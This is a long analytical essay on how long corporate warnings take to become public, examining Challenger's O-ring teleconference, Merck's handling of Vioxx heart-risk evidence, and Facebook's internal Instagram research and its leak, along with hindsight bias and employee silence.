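On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site would fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit overnight. In flight, the O-rings had to seal within a fraction of a second, and the engineers had evidence that cold slowed the rings' response. In an earlier bench test, an O-ring at 100°F stayed in contact with metal plates as they moved apart. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

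According to the Presidential Commission, Thiokol's engineers presented their charts by telephone that evening to NASA staff in Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any previous flight. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the shuttle might have to wait until April to meet it.

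Thiokol's team then left the call for half an hour. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, another engineer, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching.

Lund testified about why he changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night he found himself trying to show that it was not. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. He did not notice this reversal in what he had to prove until several days after the meeting.

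The evidence was stronger than anyone on the call realised, because nobody at NASA or Thiokol had compared how often damage occurred on colder and warmer flights. When Boisjoly said that cold had made the damage worse, someone replied that gas had also got past a ring at 75°F. The flights with damage showed no clear temperature pattern on their own. But field joints had suffered heat damage on all four flights below 65°F and on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. That figure slightly overstates the case, because the Commission chose the 65°F dividing line after the accident.

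### What the launch managers had been told

The managers who could have stopped the launch did not know about the argument. Approval passed from Mulloy to Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects, then to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager in Houston, and then to Jesse Moore at headquarters. Reinartz's deputy had advised him to alert Aldrich, but Reinartz decided not to. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters. Mulloy warned him that NASA might lose some parachutes, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later told the Commission that the O-ring question had been resolved and was a matter for his level of management.

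Aldrich, Moore and the launch director also did not know that there was a launch constraint or that Mulloy had waived it six times. The readiness papers for the flight, a stack several inches thick, did not mention O-ring problems. When the Presidential Commission's chairman asked Mulloy whom he had told, he answered, "Everyone, sir." William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard on the morning of the launch that some people at Thiokol had initially opposed it but that everyone now agreed. He wasn't in the chain of approval and told nobody above him. The Commission found that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

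Aldrich said the information was lost partly because Marshall had stopped classifying O-ring erosion as an anomaly. NASA required project managers to report every anomaly to his office, but once staff at one level considered the damage normal, the rules no longer required them to tell the next level. Normalisation therefore produced secrecy without anyone deciding on it.

That explanation is incomplete. Under the reporting rules, launch constraints had to be reported to Aldrich's level, but this one was not. Headquarters staff had also received a briefing on 19 August 1985 that listed every case of erosion. The briefing concluded that flying was safe, but the Commission judged its erosion history detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight.

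### How long the delay was

The accident ended the hazard delay, but the knowledge delay lasted until unhappy employees leaked internal memos. According to *Voyage Into History* (Harwood, 1986), NASA refused to discuss possible causes, but NBC News reported on 30 January that a booster joint had ruptured. On 3 February President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, former Secretary of State William Rogers. On 9 February The New York Times used the leaked memos to publish the history of concern about the joints. NASA had not given them to the Commission, which demanded all the documents on the joint. The next day, in a closed session, the Commission first heard about the teleconference.

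| Starting point | Delay until the accident |
|---|---|
| Ray's report on the leaking joint, 21 October 1977 | 8 years 3 months |
| Miller's first memo, 9 January 1978 | 8 years |
| Miller's second memo, 19 January 1979 | 7 years |
| First erosion in flight, 12 November 1981 | 4 years 2 months |
| Cook's memo, 23 July 1985 | 189 days |
| Boisjoly's memo, 31 July 1985 | 181 days |
| Teleconference, 27 January 1986 | 1 day |

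The hazard delay, counted from Miller's first memo, was eight years. The knowledge delay was 12 days longer, ending when the Times report showed that NASA had been warned. The public did not hear the engineers' full account of the teleconference until the hearing of 25 February, 29 days after the call.

### Whether the managers really failed to see

Many of the people involved say the managers did understand the danger. Boisjoly testified that they were "under a lot of pressure to launch", and Russell told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Thiokol's managers had agreed with the engineers before reversing themselves under pressure. The Commission concluded that they did so "to accommodate a major customer". They had reason to worry about losing NASA's business. Boisjoly had warned in July that NASA might give the contract to a competitor, and Cook testified that the agency was looking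 for a second supplier. NASA also planned to increase flights to 24 a year, and replacing a booster segment took 13 months.

Other critics object that if a whole organisation gradually came to accept the damage, as Vaughan describes, no one in particular seems accountable for overruling Boisjoly. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that her explanation had replaced power with culture.

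Vaughan at first expected to find misconduct. She told Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the Commission's report had suggested "amoral, calculating managers", but that the original records in the National Archives changed her mind. She found that NASA had consistently followed its decision-making procedures and that the Commission had misunderstood its technical language. In a likely example from the hearings, Rogers took a launch constraint to be something that stops a launch, while Mulloy meant a problem that the next readiness review had to address. In Vaughan's account, pressure shaped what engineers and managers considered normal long before the teleconference. She calls the disaster a mistake, but adds that such mistakes are "socially organized and systematically produced".

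Her claim about procedures is too strong, given that Marshall did not report the launch constraint. But the alternative explanation, that managers deliberately gambled with the crew's lives, also has a weakness. DuPont profited from its silence because the consequences came decades later, when other people were in charge. A booster failure would destroy the shuttle within minutes and soon end the careers of those who had approved the launch. Such a gamble would make sense only to managers who thought failure very unlikely, and normalisation explains how they could come to think so.

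Explaining that belief does not excuse it either. Reinartz may have sincerely thought the joint was safe and still have been wrong to keep the engineers' objections from Aldrich.

### Telling blindness from avoidance

Documents from before the accident are better evidence of what managers believed than testimony given afterwards, when everyone has a reason to say they would have stopped the launch had they known. Tobacco lawyers wrote that a fact was dangerous to the company and should stay secret. The Commission collected some 122,000 pages of documents, but its account of the joint's history quotes no comparable memo from NASA or Thiokol. In the teleconference, Mulloy made much the same argument for flying that Marshall had put in writing in 1982.

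Neither the managers nor the engineers who wanted to stop the launch compared damaged and undamaged flights by temperature, although the check was easy and would have been the engineers' best argument. A manager who suspects bad news may avoid a test that would confirm it, but these engineers had no such motive. Failure to see the evidence is therefore the better explanation, at least for this comparison.

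Unequal standards of proof are evidence against an honest failure to notice a danger, because someone who has honestly missed it should ask for about as much evidence that it is safe to go on as that it is necessary to stop. In the teleconference, NASA's managers rejected the engineers' data as inconclusive but accepted a launch at temperatures far below any the shuttle had flown in. If the people who decide to carry on after a warning record what would have persuaded them to stop, an outsider can apply this test to their decision. This includes the judgement of OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026 that an alert did not require a halt, if they kept such a record.

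In 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke apart on re-entry, killing another crew of seven. Vaughan was asked to join the investigation board, and Columbia Magazine reports that its findings echoed those on Challenger. A second accident under different managers suggests that the cause lay in the organisation, and makes it hard to blame the first on a few reckless individuals. But the pressure to keep flying may also have continued after the managers of 1986 left, so the second accident does not show whether their successors failed to see the danger or chose not to look for it.

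## Uncertain evidence: Vioxx and the problem of hindsight

Some of the delay after a warning is the time it takes to find out whether the warning is right. The strongest example is Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that the American drug company Merck sold from May 1999. Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004, after a trial showed that it made heart attacks and strokes more likely. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80 million people had taken it by then. Merck's staff had written about a possible danger to the heart more than seven years before the withdrawal, but for the first three of those years nobody knew whether it was real.

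### A worry without a test

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain, but blocking COX-1 harms the stomach lining and can cause fatal bleeding. Merck designed Vioxx to block only COX-2. But blocking COX-1 also makes blood less likely to clot, which is how aspirin protects the heart, and Vioxx would lack that effect.

Merck employees saw the problem early, according to e-mails quoted in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* by the pharmacologist Harvey Berman, a severe critic of the company. In 1996 some of them saw a "substantial chance" of more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx. On 25 February 1997 Briggs Morrison, a Merck executive, argued against barring trial patients from taking aspirin, because without it "you will get more thrombotic events and kill the drug". Alise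 Reicin, a Merck scientist, replied that the company could exclude patients with heart disease, so that a difference between the groups "would not be evident".

Berman reads these e-mails as proof that Merck knew, but Morrison's point would hold even if Vioxx had no effect on the heart, because older painkillers gave patients some protection against clots and Vioxx did not. Reicin's suggestion is harder to defend, because its stated advantage was that the trial would be less likely to show a difference.

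A more specific reason for concern came that October. In a small trial led by Garret FitzGerald of the University of Pennsylvania, Vioxx reduced urinary traces of prostacyclin, which prevents clots, but not of thromboxane, which promotes them. FitzGerald suggested that this imbalance might cause clots in susceptible people. He later testified that without a placebo-controlled trial the idea was "conjecture and open to interpretation", according to federal judge Stanley Chesler's 2015 opinion in a suit by Merck's investors, *In re Merck & Co., Inc. Securities, Derivative & "ERISA" Litigation*.

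Edward Scolnick, the head of Merck's research laboratories, had an epidemiologist compare the rate of heart problems in the Vioxx trials with the rate among placebo patients in trials of two other Merck drugs. Among women, the rate was more than twice as high in the Vioxx trials, but the epidemiologist attributed the difference to an unusually low rate in the comparison group. Most of the Vioxx trials were still blinded, so he could not separate patients on Vioxx from those on other painkillers or placebo, which would have diluted any effect of the drug. In May 1998 Merck's outside scientific advisers called the urine results "important" but "not the basis for any conclusion". They urged the company to collect heart data from its trials and to bring the drug to patients as soon as feasible.

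McMahon and Scott's *Merck & Co., Inc., et al. v. Richard Reynolds et al* describes an internal study from 1998 that suggested more heart and circulatory problems with Vioxx than with placebo, and that Merck did not publish for several years. But the company's application to the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included an analysis of 60 trials that found similar rates of clotting problems with Vioxx, placebo and older painkillers. The FDA approved the drug on 20 May 1999.

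### Two explanations for one result

By then Merck had begun VIGOR, a trial to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. Half of its 8,076 patients took Vioxx, at twice the highest dose approved for osteoarthritis, and half took naproxen. On 9 March 2000 a group of Merck scientists saw the results. Vioxx had roughly halved serious stomach problems, but patients taking it had suffered 20 heart attacks, compared with four among those taking naproxen.

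The same day, Scolnick e-mailed colleagues that the heart problems were "clearly there" and "mechanism based as we worried it was". He also called Vioxx "a great drug" and compared the risk with the known side effects of three other Merck medicines. Reicin later testified that her first impression was also that Vioxx had caused the difference.

But VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them. Merck's defence depends on this. Naproxen blocks COX-1 and could plausibly work like aspirin. The company reviewed its osteoarthritis trials and patient reports, and partly unblinded two trials that compared Vioxx with placebo in elderly people with Alzheimer's disease. It said it found no sign of extra heart problems in any of them. According to the minutes of a meeting that month, Scolnick said he could not tell "whether naproxen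 is improving things or VIOXX is making it worse".

In March 2000 the naproxen explanation was unlikely but not absurd. If Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented four out of five heart attacks. Aspirin prevents about 30%, according to trials that Berman cites. But the estimate for naproxen was based on only 24 heart attacks, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 1.7 to 20. At the bottom of that range, naproxen would have had to prevent only about 40%.

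Merck published the finding on 27 March, 18 days after its scientists saw it. Its press release reported fewer clotting problems among patients on naproxen and called this "consistent with naproxen's ability to block platelet aggregation", the clumping of blood cells that starts a clot. Merck admitted that no clinical study had shown such an effect from naproxen before, but it did not mention that Vioxx might be the cause or disclose its own scientists' doubts about the result.

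### The heart attacks left out of the paper

The New England Journal of Medicine published VIGOR on 23 November 2000. The paper gave the stomach results as the risk with Vioxx relative to naproxen, but reversed the comparison for heart attacks and reported a lower risk with naproxen. It also left out three heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group.

The journal's editors learned of the three missing heart attacks in 2001, when the FDA released updated figures, but assumed that they had happened too late for the authors to include. Lawyers suing Merck later obtained a memo dated 5 July 2000, which showed that at least two of the authors had known about the heart attacks four and a half months before publication. In December 2005 the editors published a formal warning to readers. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) also reported that someone had deleted other data on heart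 problems from the manuscript two days before Merck first submitted it.

Thomas Schnitzer, one of the paper's academic authors, defended it in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). He said the trial's independent safety board had set a cut-off date for counting heart problems, and that researchers must not change such rules once they have seen the data. The cut-off for stomach problems was about two weeks later, which he called unfortunate. He and the other authors outside Merck did not learn of the three heart attacks until months after publication. He also said the deleted table had been empty.

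A fixed cut-off is good practice for the main analysis of a trial, but authors can still mention later events in a sentence. Schnitzer is right that the omission made little difference to the overall result, since the relative risk was 4.25 without the three heart attacks and 5.00 with them. The omission mattered more for the paper's reassuring claim that the extra risk was confined to patients who should have been taking aspirin for their hearts. Among the other patients, including the three raised the number of heart attacks on Vioxx from nine to twelve, compared with four on naproxen. The difference between the drugs is not statistically significant with either count, but Curfman and colleagues concluded that the claim was misleading.

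### From the committee to the withdrawal

On 8 February 2001 a committee of outside experts discussed the full VIGOR figures at a public FDA meeting. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist, thought the data suggested "at least in part" that naproxen was protective. The committee advised the FDA to mention the heart risk on the label, and nobody proposed withdrawing the drug. Berman points out that seven of the ten invited experts had declared interests in the companies whose drugs they were reviewing that week. Six months later Nissen and two colleagues published a review that called a trial of the drugs' effect on the heart "mandatory".

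Merck was still telling doctors that Vioxx was safe for the heart. In September 2001 the FDA objected in a public letter that the naproxen explanation was hypothetical and that there was another "reasonable explanation", namely that Vioxx promoted clots. The warning reached the label in April 2002, 22 months after Merck had sent VIGOR to the agency, according to the dates in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

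The APPROVe trial, which ended the dispute, tested whether Vioxx could prevent colon polyps. It compared the drug with placebo, so naproxen could not explain the result. The cardiologist Eric Topol reported in *Failing the Public Health* (2004) that, among about 2,600 patients, 3.5% of those on Vioxx had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% of those on placebo. Merck stopped the trial and withdrew the drug worldwide.

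This record supports Merck's account that it acted once it had proof, but the company also influenced how long it took to get that proof. Berman reports that in 2000 Merck discussed a trial designed to test Vioxx's effect on the heart, but staff saw no "compelling marketing need" for it and feared it would send the wrong signal. Topol wrote that the risk came to light "only by happenstance". A company cannot fairly blame a delay on uncertainty if it declined to do the study that would have reduced that uncertainty.

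### When the pooled trials showed the risk

Researchers have since tried to establish when the danger became visible. Their main tool is cumulative meta-analysis, which pools trials in date order and recalculates the result each time a new one arrives. A simple version averages the logarithms of the trials' relative risks:

pooled ln(RR) = Σ wᵢ ln(RRᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

where the weight wᵢ is one divided by the variance of trial i's result. For rare events in groups of equal size, the variance is about 1/a + 1/b, where a and b are the numbers of events in the two groups, so trials with more events count for more.

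Suppose three trials of a drug report 3 heart attacks in the drug group against 2 in the control group, then 8 against 4, then 20 against 10. After the first trial, the relative risk is 1.5, with a confidence interval from 0.25 to 9. Pooling the first two trials gives 1.8, with an interval from 0.7 to 5. Pooling all three gives 1.9, and the interval (1.1 to 3.5) now excludes 1, which would mean no effect, although no single trial excludes it alone.

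In *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), Peter Jüni and colleagues applied this method to 18 trials comparing Vioxx with placebo or another painkiller. By the end of 2000, the trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk of a heart attack on Vioxx was 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). They also pooled 11 observational studies of naproxen and found that it reduced heart attacks by about 14%, far too little to explain the VIGOR result. They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn Vioxx several years earlier.

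The date is less certain than it looks. VIGOR supplied 24 of the 52 heart attacks, and the pooled trials before it showed no clear increase in risk. In the trials against placebo alone the relative risk was 1.04, but there were so few heart attacks that the true figure could have been anywhere from a third of that to three times as high. The case against the naproxen explanation therefore depended on the observational studies, and ten of the 11 appeared in 2002 or later. At the end of 2000 an analyst could have seen that patients on Vioxx were having more heart attacks, but would have had much less evidence about why.

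Joseph Ross and colleagues (2009) avoided the naproxen problem by using only placebo-controlled trials. HCPLive reports that they had individual patient data from all 30 such trials that Merck ran before September 2004, with 20,152 participants. They counted deaths from any cause together with heart attacks, strokes and other clotting problems. By December 2000, the risk with Vioxx was 2.18 times that with placebo, but the confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 5.81, so chance could still explain the increase. By June 2001, the relative risk was 1.35 and just reached the usual threshold of statistical significance. By the time Merck withdrew the drug, it was 1.43.

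Nobody outside Merck could have done this analysis at the time. Six of the trials became known only through lawsuits, according to MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* Merck rejected the analysis as flawed, and everyone who wrote it had consulted for people suing the company.

Both analyses also share a statistical weakness, because each new look at accumulating data is another chance for a harmless drug to appear dangerous. With ten evenly spaced looks, the chance that at least one will cross the 5% significance threshold is about 19%, so a safety team that checks repeatedly needs a stricter threshold. A result that only just reaches significance, like that of June 2001, is a good reason to investigate urgently but a weaker one to withdraw a drug.

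Patient records suggest a similar period. Moslemzadeh and colleagues searched the records of British general practitioners for heart attacks, strokes and heart failure among Vioxx users. When they compared each patient's use of the drug just before the event with that patient's earlier use, the danger showed up two years after launch, in 2001. When they compared patients who had such events with similar patients who had not, it showed up after three years. They acknowledge that the first method exaggerates the risk while use of a drug is growing, and its estimate of the relative risk fell from 3.9 after two years to 1.8 over the whole period. They also knew which side effect to look for, whereas a safety team in 2001 would have had to pick it out from many others.

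### Dividing the delay

The count starts with Morrison's e-mail of 25 February 1997, because the 1996 e-mails are vaguer. The hazard delay was almost four years, ending on 8 February 2001, when the public could learn from an FDA meeting that Vioxx might harm the heart. The earlier press release did not end this delay, because it presented the heart attack results as evidence of a benefit from naproxen. The knowledge delay was about seven years and eight months, ending on 1 November 2004, when The Wall Street Journal reported on the internal e-mails.

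Patients remained exposed for longer than the hazard delay, because Merck went on selling the drug. The time from Morrison's e-mail to the withdrawal divides into three periods, using Ross and colleagues' date for the middle boundary:

| Period | Length | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| February 1997 to March 2000 | 3 years | A plausible mechanism and no conclusive trial |
| March 2000 to June 2001 | 15 months | Five times as many heart attacks as with naproxen, with two possible explanations |
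| June 2001 to September 2004 | 3 years 3 months | A higher risk than with placebo, visible in Merck's pooled data |

Real uncertainty explains most of the first period and part of the second, when the cause was unclear but Merck presented it as settled. In January 2001 Scolnick told the chief executive that it was "impossible to prove" that naproxen explained the whole difference. He did not say much the same in public until that October, when he told The New York Times, "Naproxen lowers the heart attack rate, or Vioxx raises it." Merck withheld its doubts about the cause for 19 months.

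The third period was avoidable, but not necessarily all concealment. Merck's pooled analysis, published in 2001, found no excess of heart problems, and none of the documents described here shows that the company had done Ross and colleagues' calculation and hidden the result. That August, however, Morrison complained that colleagues were "fitting the data to a hypothesis". Failing to look for evidence of harm has the same effect on patients as hiding it, but is much harder to prove in court.

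How long honest uncertainty lasts also depends on how common the harm is. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so no doctor could tell which ones Vioxx had caused. In February 2005, Biogen told the FDA that a patient in a trial of its multiple sclerosis drug Tysabri had fallen ill with what proved to be a rare brain infection. Ten days later, it announced that it was pulling the drug, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firms Face Tricky Questions on What, When to Disclose*.

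### Hindsight and false alarms

Anyone who reads Morrison's e-mail today knows how the story ended. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that knowing an outcome makes people think it was more likely. He gave people a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory about a one in three chance. Those who were told that the British had won put it at more than half, and other groups also gave a higher probability to whichever outcome he had told them was true. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, and they still overestimated its likelihood.

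In a related study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to predict what would happen on President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When they later recalled their predictions, the students tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Hindsight bias therefore affects judges and also witnesses, including employees who recall after a disaster that they saw it coming.

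As with Challenger, judgements recorded before the outcome are a better guide than later ones. The two for VIGOR disagree. Merck's scientists first thought that Vioxx was to blame, while the FDA's committee, which had more time but also worse conflicts of interest than it should have had, could not decide. Together, these judgements suggest that by early 2001 a competent reader would have considered harm a serious possibility, but not a certainty.

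Old warnings also look more reliable than they were because false alarms rarely become public. Suppose that employees at many drug companies write 1,000 memos about possible side effects, and 50 turn out to be right. Lawsuits make 40 of those 50 public. Only ten of the 950 mistaken memos become public, because people rarely sue over a harm that did not happen. A historian who collects the public memos will find that 80% were right, but a manager who received any one of the original 1,000 had only a 5% chance of receiving a correct one. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a complete set of internal warnings from which to calculate the real ones. The same problem affects Boisjoly's memo on the O-rings and the papers from DuPont.

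Acting on false alarms can also harm patients. If Merck had abandoned Vioxx in 1997 over an untested theory, and the theory had proved wrong, patients would have kept taking drugs that can cause fatal stomach bleeding. When few warnings prove correct, a company can reasonably decline to withdraw a drug over one e-mail. That defense is weak for the period after March 2000, when a large trial supported the warning.

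Different decisions require different amounts of evidence. In 2011, seven years after Merck withdrew Vioxx, the Texas Supreme Court ruled that the family of a man who had taken the drug had not presented reliable evidence that it could have caused his death, as Merck (2011) announced. Courts require strong proof before they award damages, and a company can reasonably want strong evidence before it gives up a useful medicine. But a company can tell doctors that a trial result has two possible explanations as long as both are plausible. Merck could have done that in its March 2000 press release, and patients with weak hearts could then have chosen another painkiller while the research continued.

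## Employees who cannot speak: Facebook's internal research

Merck's scientists worried about Vioxx in e-mails that the public first read a month after the company withdrew the drug. The scientists had not published the e-mails, and few employees in their position would. Employment contracts usually forbid staff to disclose internal research, anyone who leaks it risks losing their job, and a judge may seal documents that reach a court. Some delays may therefore be long because the people who understand the danger cannot safely talk about it.

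Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, is the best-known example. Its researchers studied how Instagram, the company's photo-sharing app, affected teenagers, and the public learned of their findings only because an employee copied them.

### What the researchers wrote

In October 2019 Facebook's researchers gave colleagues a presentation on the mental health of American and British teenagers. They wrote on one slide, "Teens blame Instagram for increases in the rate of anxiety and depression." On another, they reported that 13% of British and 6% of American teenage users with suicidal thoughts traced those thoughts to Instagram. A presentation on "hard life moments" that November included the line "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls".

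The researchers gave their most serious warning in March 2020. They wrote that the pressure to look perfect and an addictive product could push teenagers towards eating disorders and depression, according to *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021). The researchers also wrote that Instagram's Explore page, where an algorithm chooses the posts, could lead users deeper into harmful content.

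Unlike the warnings about Challenger's O-rings, Facebook's research reached the top of the organisation. Senior executives reviewed it, and a 2020 presentation to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited it. But Facebook did not share it with outsiders. In January 2020 Instagram staff briefed Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist worried about social media's effects on teenagers, without telling him that they had research showing a problem. In August 2021 two senators asked Zuckerberg for the company's studies. Facebook's six-page reply included none of them. The company said it kept its research confidential "to promote frank and open dialogue and brainstorming internally".

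### How the slides got out

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager working on political misinformation. She later said she lost faith in the company when it broke up her team after the 2020 election. She copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, left in May 2021 and gave the material to The Wall Street Journal, which published its article about Instagram on 14 September.

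Haugen's lawyers also filed at least eight complaints with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors. Staying silent is often lawful, so the complaints argued that Facebook had misled investors through public statements that its own research contradicted. Haugen revealed her identity on the television programme *60 Minutes* on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later.

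Facebook published the October and November 2019 presentations, with its own notes on each slide, on 29 September. Minutes earlier, the Journal had told Facebook that it would publish them in an hour, according to TechYes' *This is Facebook's internal research on the mental health effects of Instagram*. The Journal then released four more.

### Meta's reply

Facebook's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), argued in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that the Journal had misrepresented the findings. The "one in three" slide covered twelve problems, and for eleven of them, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Among girls who had felt sad, for example, 57% said it helped and 9% said it made things worse. Body image was the exception, though 22% said Instagram helped and 45.5% saw no difference. The remark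 about anxiety and depression came from focus groups of only 40 teenagers, all already struggling. None of the research could show what caused teenagers' problems.

The slides largely support these points. Facebook disclosed in its notes to *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* that fewer than 150 girls, spread across six countries, had answered the question about body image. Even in a random sample of 150, the margin of error would be about 7.5 percentage points, so the true share of such girls who felt worse could be anywhere from 25% to 40%. The gap between those who felt worse and those who felt better could be due to chance.

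The figures on suicidal thoughts were weaker still because they rested on the answers of 16 teenagers, about 1% of those surveyed, as Facebook noted on the October slides. The chart also left out teenagers who said none of their problems had started on Instagram. This omission alone roughly doubled the percentages.

But the reply also had weaknesses. Raychoudhury complained that the Journal had not made clear that "one in three" applied only to girls with body image problems, but the Journal's sentence did refer to "teen girls who experience the issues". If self-reports cannot show that Instagram harms teenagers, the favourable answers on eleven problems are no more reliable than the unfavourable ones on body image. Facebook published two presentations, but not the March 2020 research, which contained the most serious warning.

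### Project Mercury

Facebook also tried a better method in 2020, when its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study what happens when people stop using Facebook. In the study, called Project Mercury, people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. School districts suing Meta obtained the documents, and the findings became public in unredacted court filings in November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The districts allege that Meta shut the project down because it disliked the results.

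According to LegalReader, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the project was a pilot meant to find a way around "expectation effects", and that the company stopped it because it had not worked. People who quit Facebook know they have quit, so those who have heard that Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better even if quitting had no effect. There is no placebo version of quitting to control for this. Some Meta staff nevertheless rejected the company's view that press coverage had influenced the results, according to Fast Company.

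The flaw was a poor reason to keep the findings private. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported a similar experiment. They paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks and found a small improvement in well-being, about 0.09 standard deviations. Their participants also knew that they had quit, but because the study was published, readers could judge how much that mattered.

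MTV Lebanon reports that the districts also accuse Meta of lying to Congress when it said it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Project Mercury is weak evidence for that accusation, since the quoted findings concern Facebook users in general. The quotations also come from a filing by the districts' lawyers, who had reason to pick the most damaging passages.

### The trials of 2026

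In March 2026 a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta. It found that the company had knowingly damaged the mental health of children and had hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its apps. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly to treat young people, and the company said it would appeal (Ortutay and Yu, 2026, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*). Meta is also appealing a Los Angeles jury's verdict that it was to blame for social media addiction (ABC News, 2026, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*).

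Meta has settled other cases. In May it settled with a Kentucky school district, leaving about 1,200 other districts with claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit*. The largest case, brought by state attorneys general, went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August and settled eight days later. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the guaranteed payments at $12 billion. Meta will owe about $5 billion more only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent obligations. The company admitted no wrongdoing, and the judge approved the agreement the day it was reached, according to the Daily Journal. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* reports that Meta also settled with Texas for about $1 billion.

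In October, Meta settled with a teenage plaintiff during another trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Individuals and school districts can still sue.

Settlements bring money and new safety features, but they also cut off testimony. The Oakland trial was due to last until the end of October, and Ortutay's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg was expected to testify. An independent auditor will now have access to Meta's data and staff, and JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the auditor will publish summaries. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the full reports confidential.

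### The delay for each document

The general danger was public before Facebook's researchers wrote about it. In 2017, Britain's Royal Society for Public Health ranked Instagram the worst of five social media platforms for young people's mental health. The general danger therefore had no hazard delay, and the table gives the knowledge delay for each document.

| Document | Written | Became public | Delay |
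|---|---|---|---|
| Slides on teenagers' mental health | October 2019 | September 2021, leak | 23 months |
| Slides on "hard life moments" | November 2019 | September 2021, leak | 22 months |
| Research on body image | March 2020 | September 2021, leak | 18 months |
| Project Mercury | 2020 | November 2025, lawsuit | 4 years 10 months to 5 years 10 months |
| Arturo Béjar's e-mail to executives | October 2021 | November 2023, whistleblower | 25 months |

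Béjar had led child safety work at Facebook and later returned as a consultant. On the day Haugen testified to the Senate, he wrote to Zuckerberg and other executives about how often teenagers received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram. He went public two years later.

The three documents Haugen leaked stayed secret for about three to four fewer years than Project Mercury did. This compares only one leak with one group of lawsuits, but it suggests how much longer the documents might have stayed secret if she had not copied them.

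### Contracts and fear

A confidentiality clause stops employees from disclosing what they learned at work. A non-disparagement clause stops them from criticising the company, even if they use only public information. Companies often ask for a non-disparagement clause in exchange for severance pay, and OpenAI's exit agreements tied the clause to departing employees' equity until 2024.

Meta has enforced such a clause. In March 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published *Careless People*, a critical memoir. Meta took her to arbitration under her severance agreement, and the arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. The book stayed on sale, and she testified to the Senate in April. The threat of arbitration may be enough to silence employees who have less to say or less money.

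People also withhold bad news even when no contract requires it. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from several industries. Of these, 85% recalled at least one time when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. They often feared being seen as troublemakers or damaging a relationship, and many thought speaking up would change nothing. The sample was small, and many of the concerns were ordinary complaints about colleagues or working conditions, not dangers to the public.

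In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser reported an experiment in which students were more willing to pass on a message to another person when the news was good. They called this the MUM effect. The students had not caused the bad news and could not be punished for it, so fear of dismissal is not the only reason for silence.

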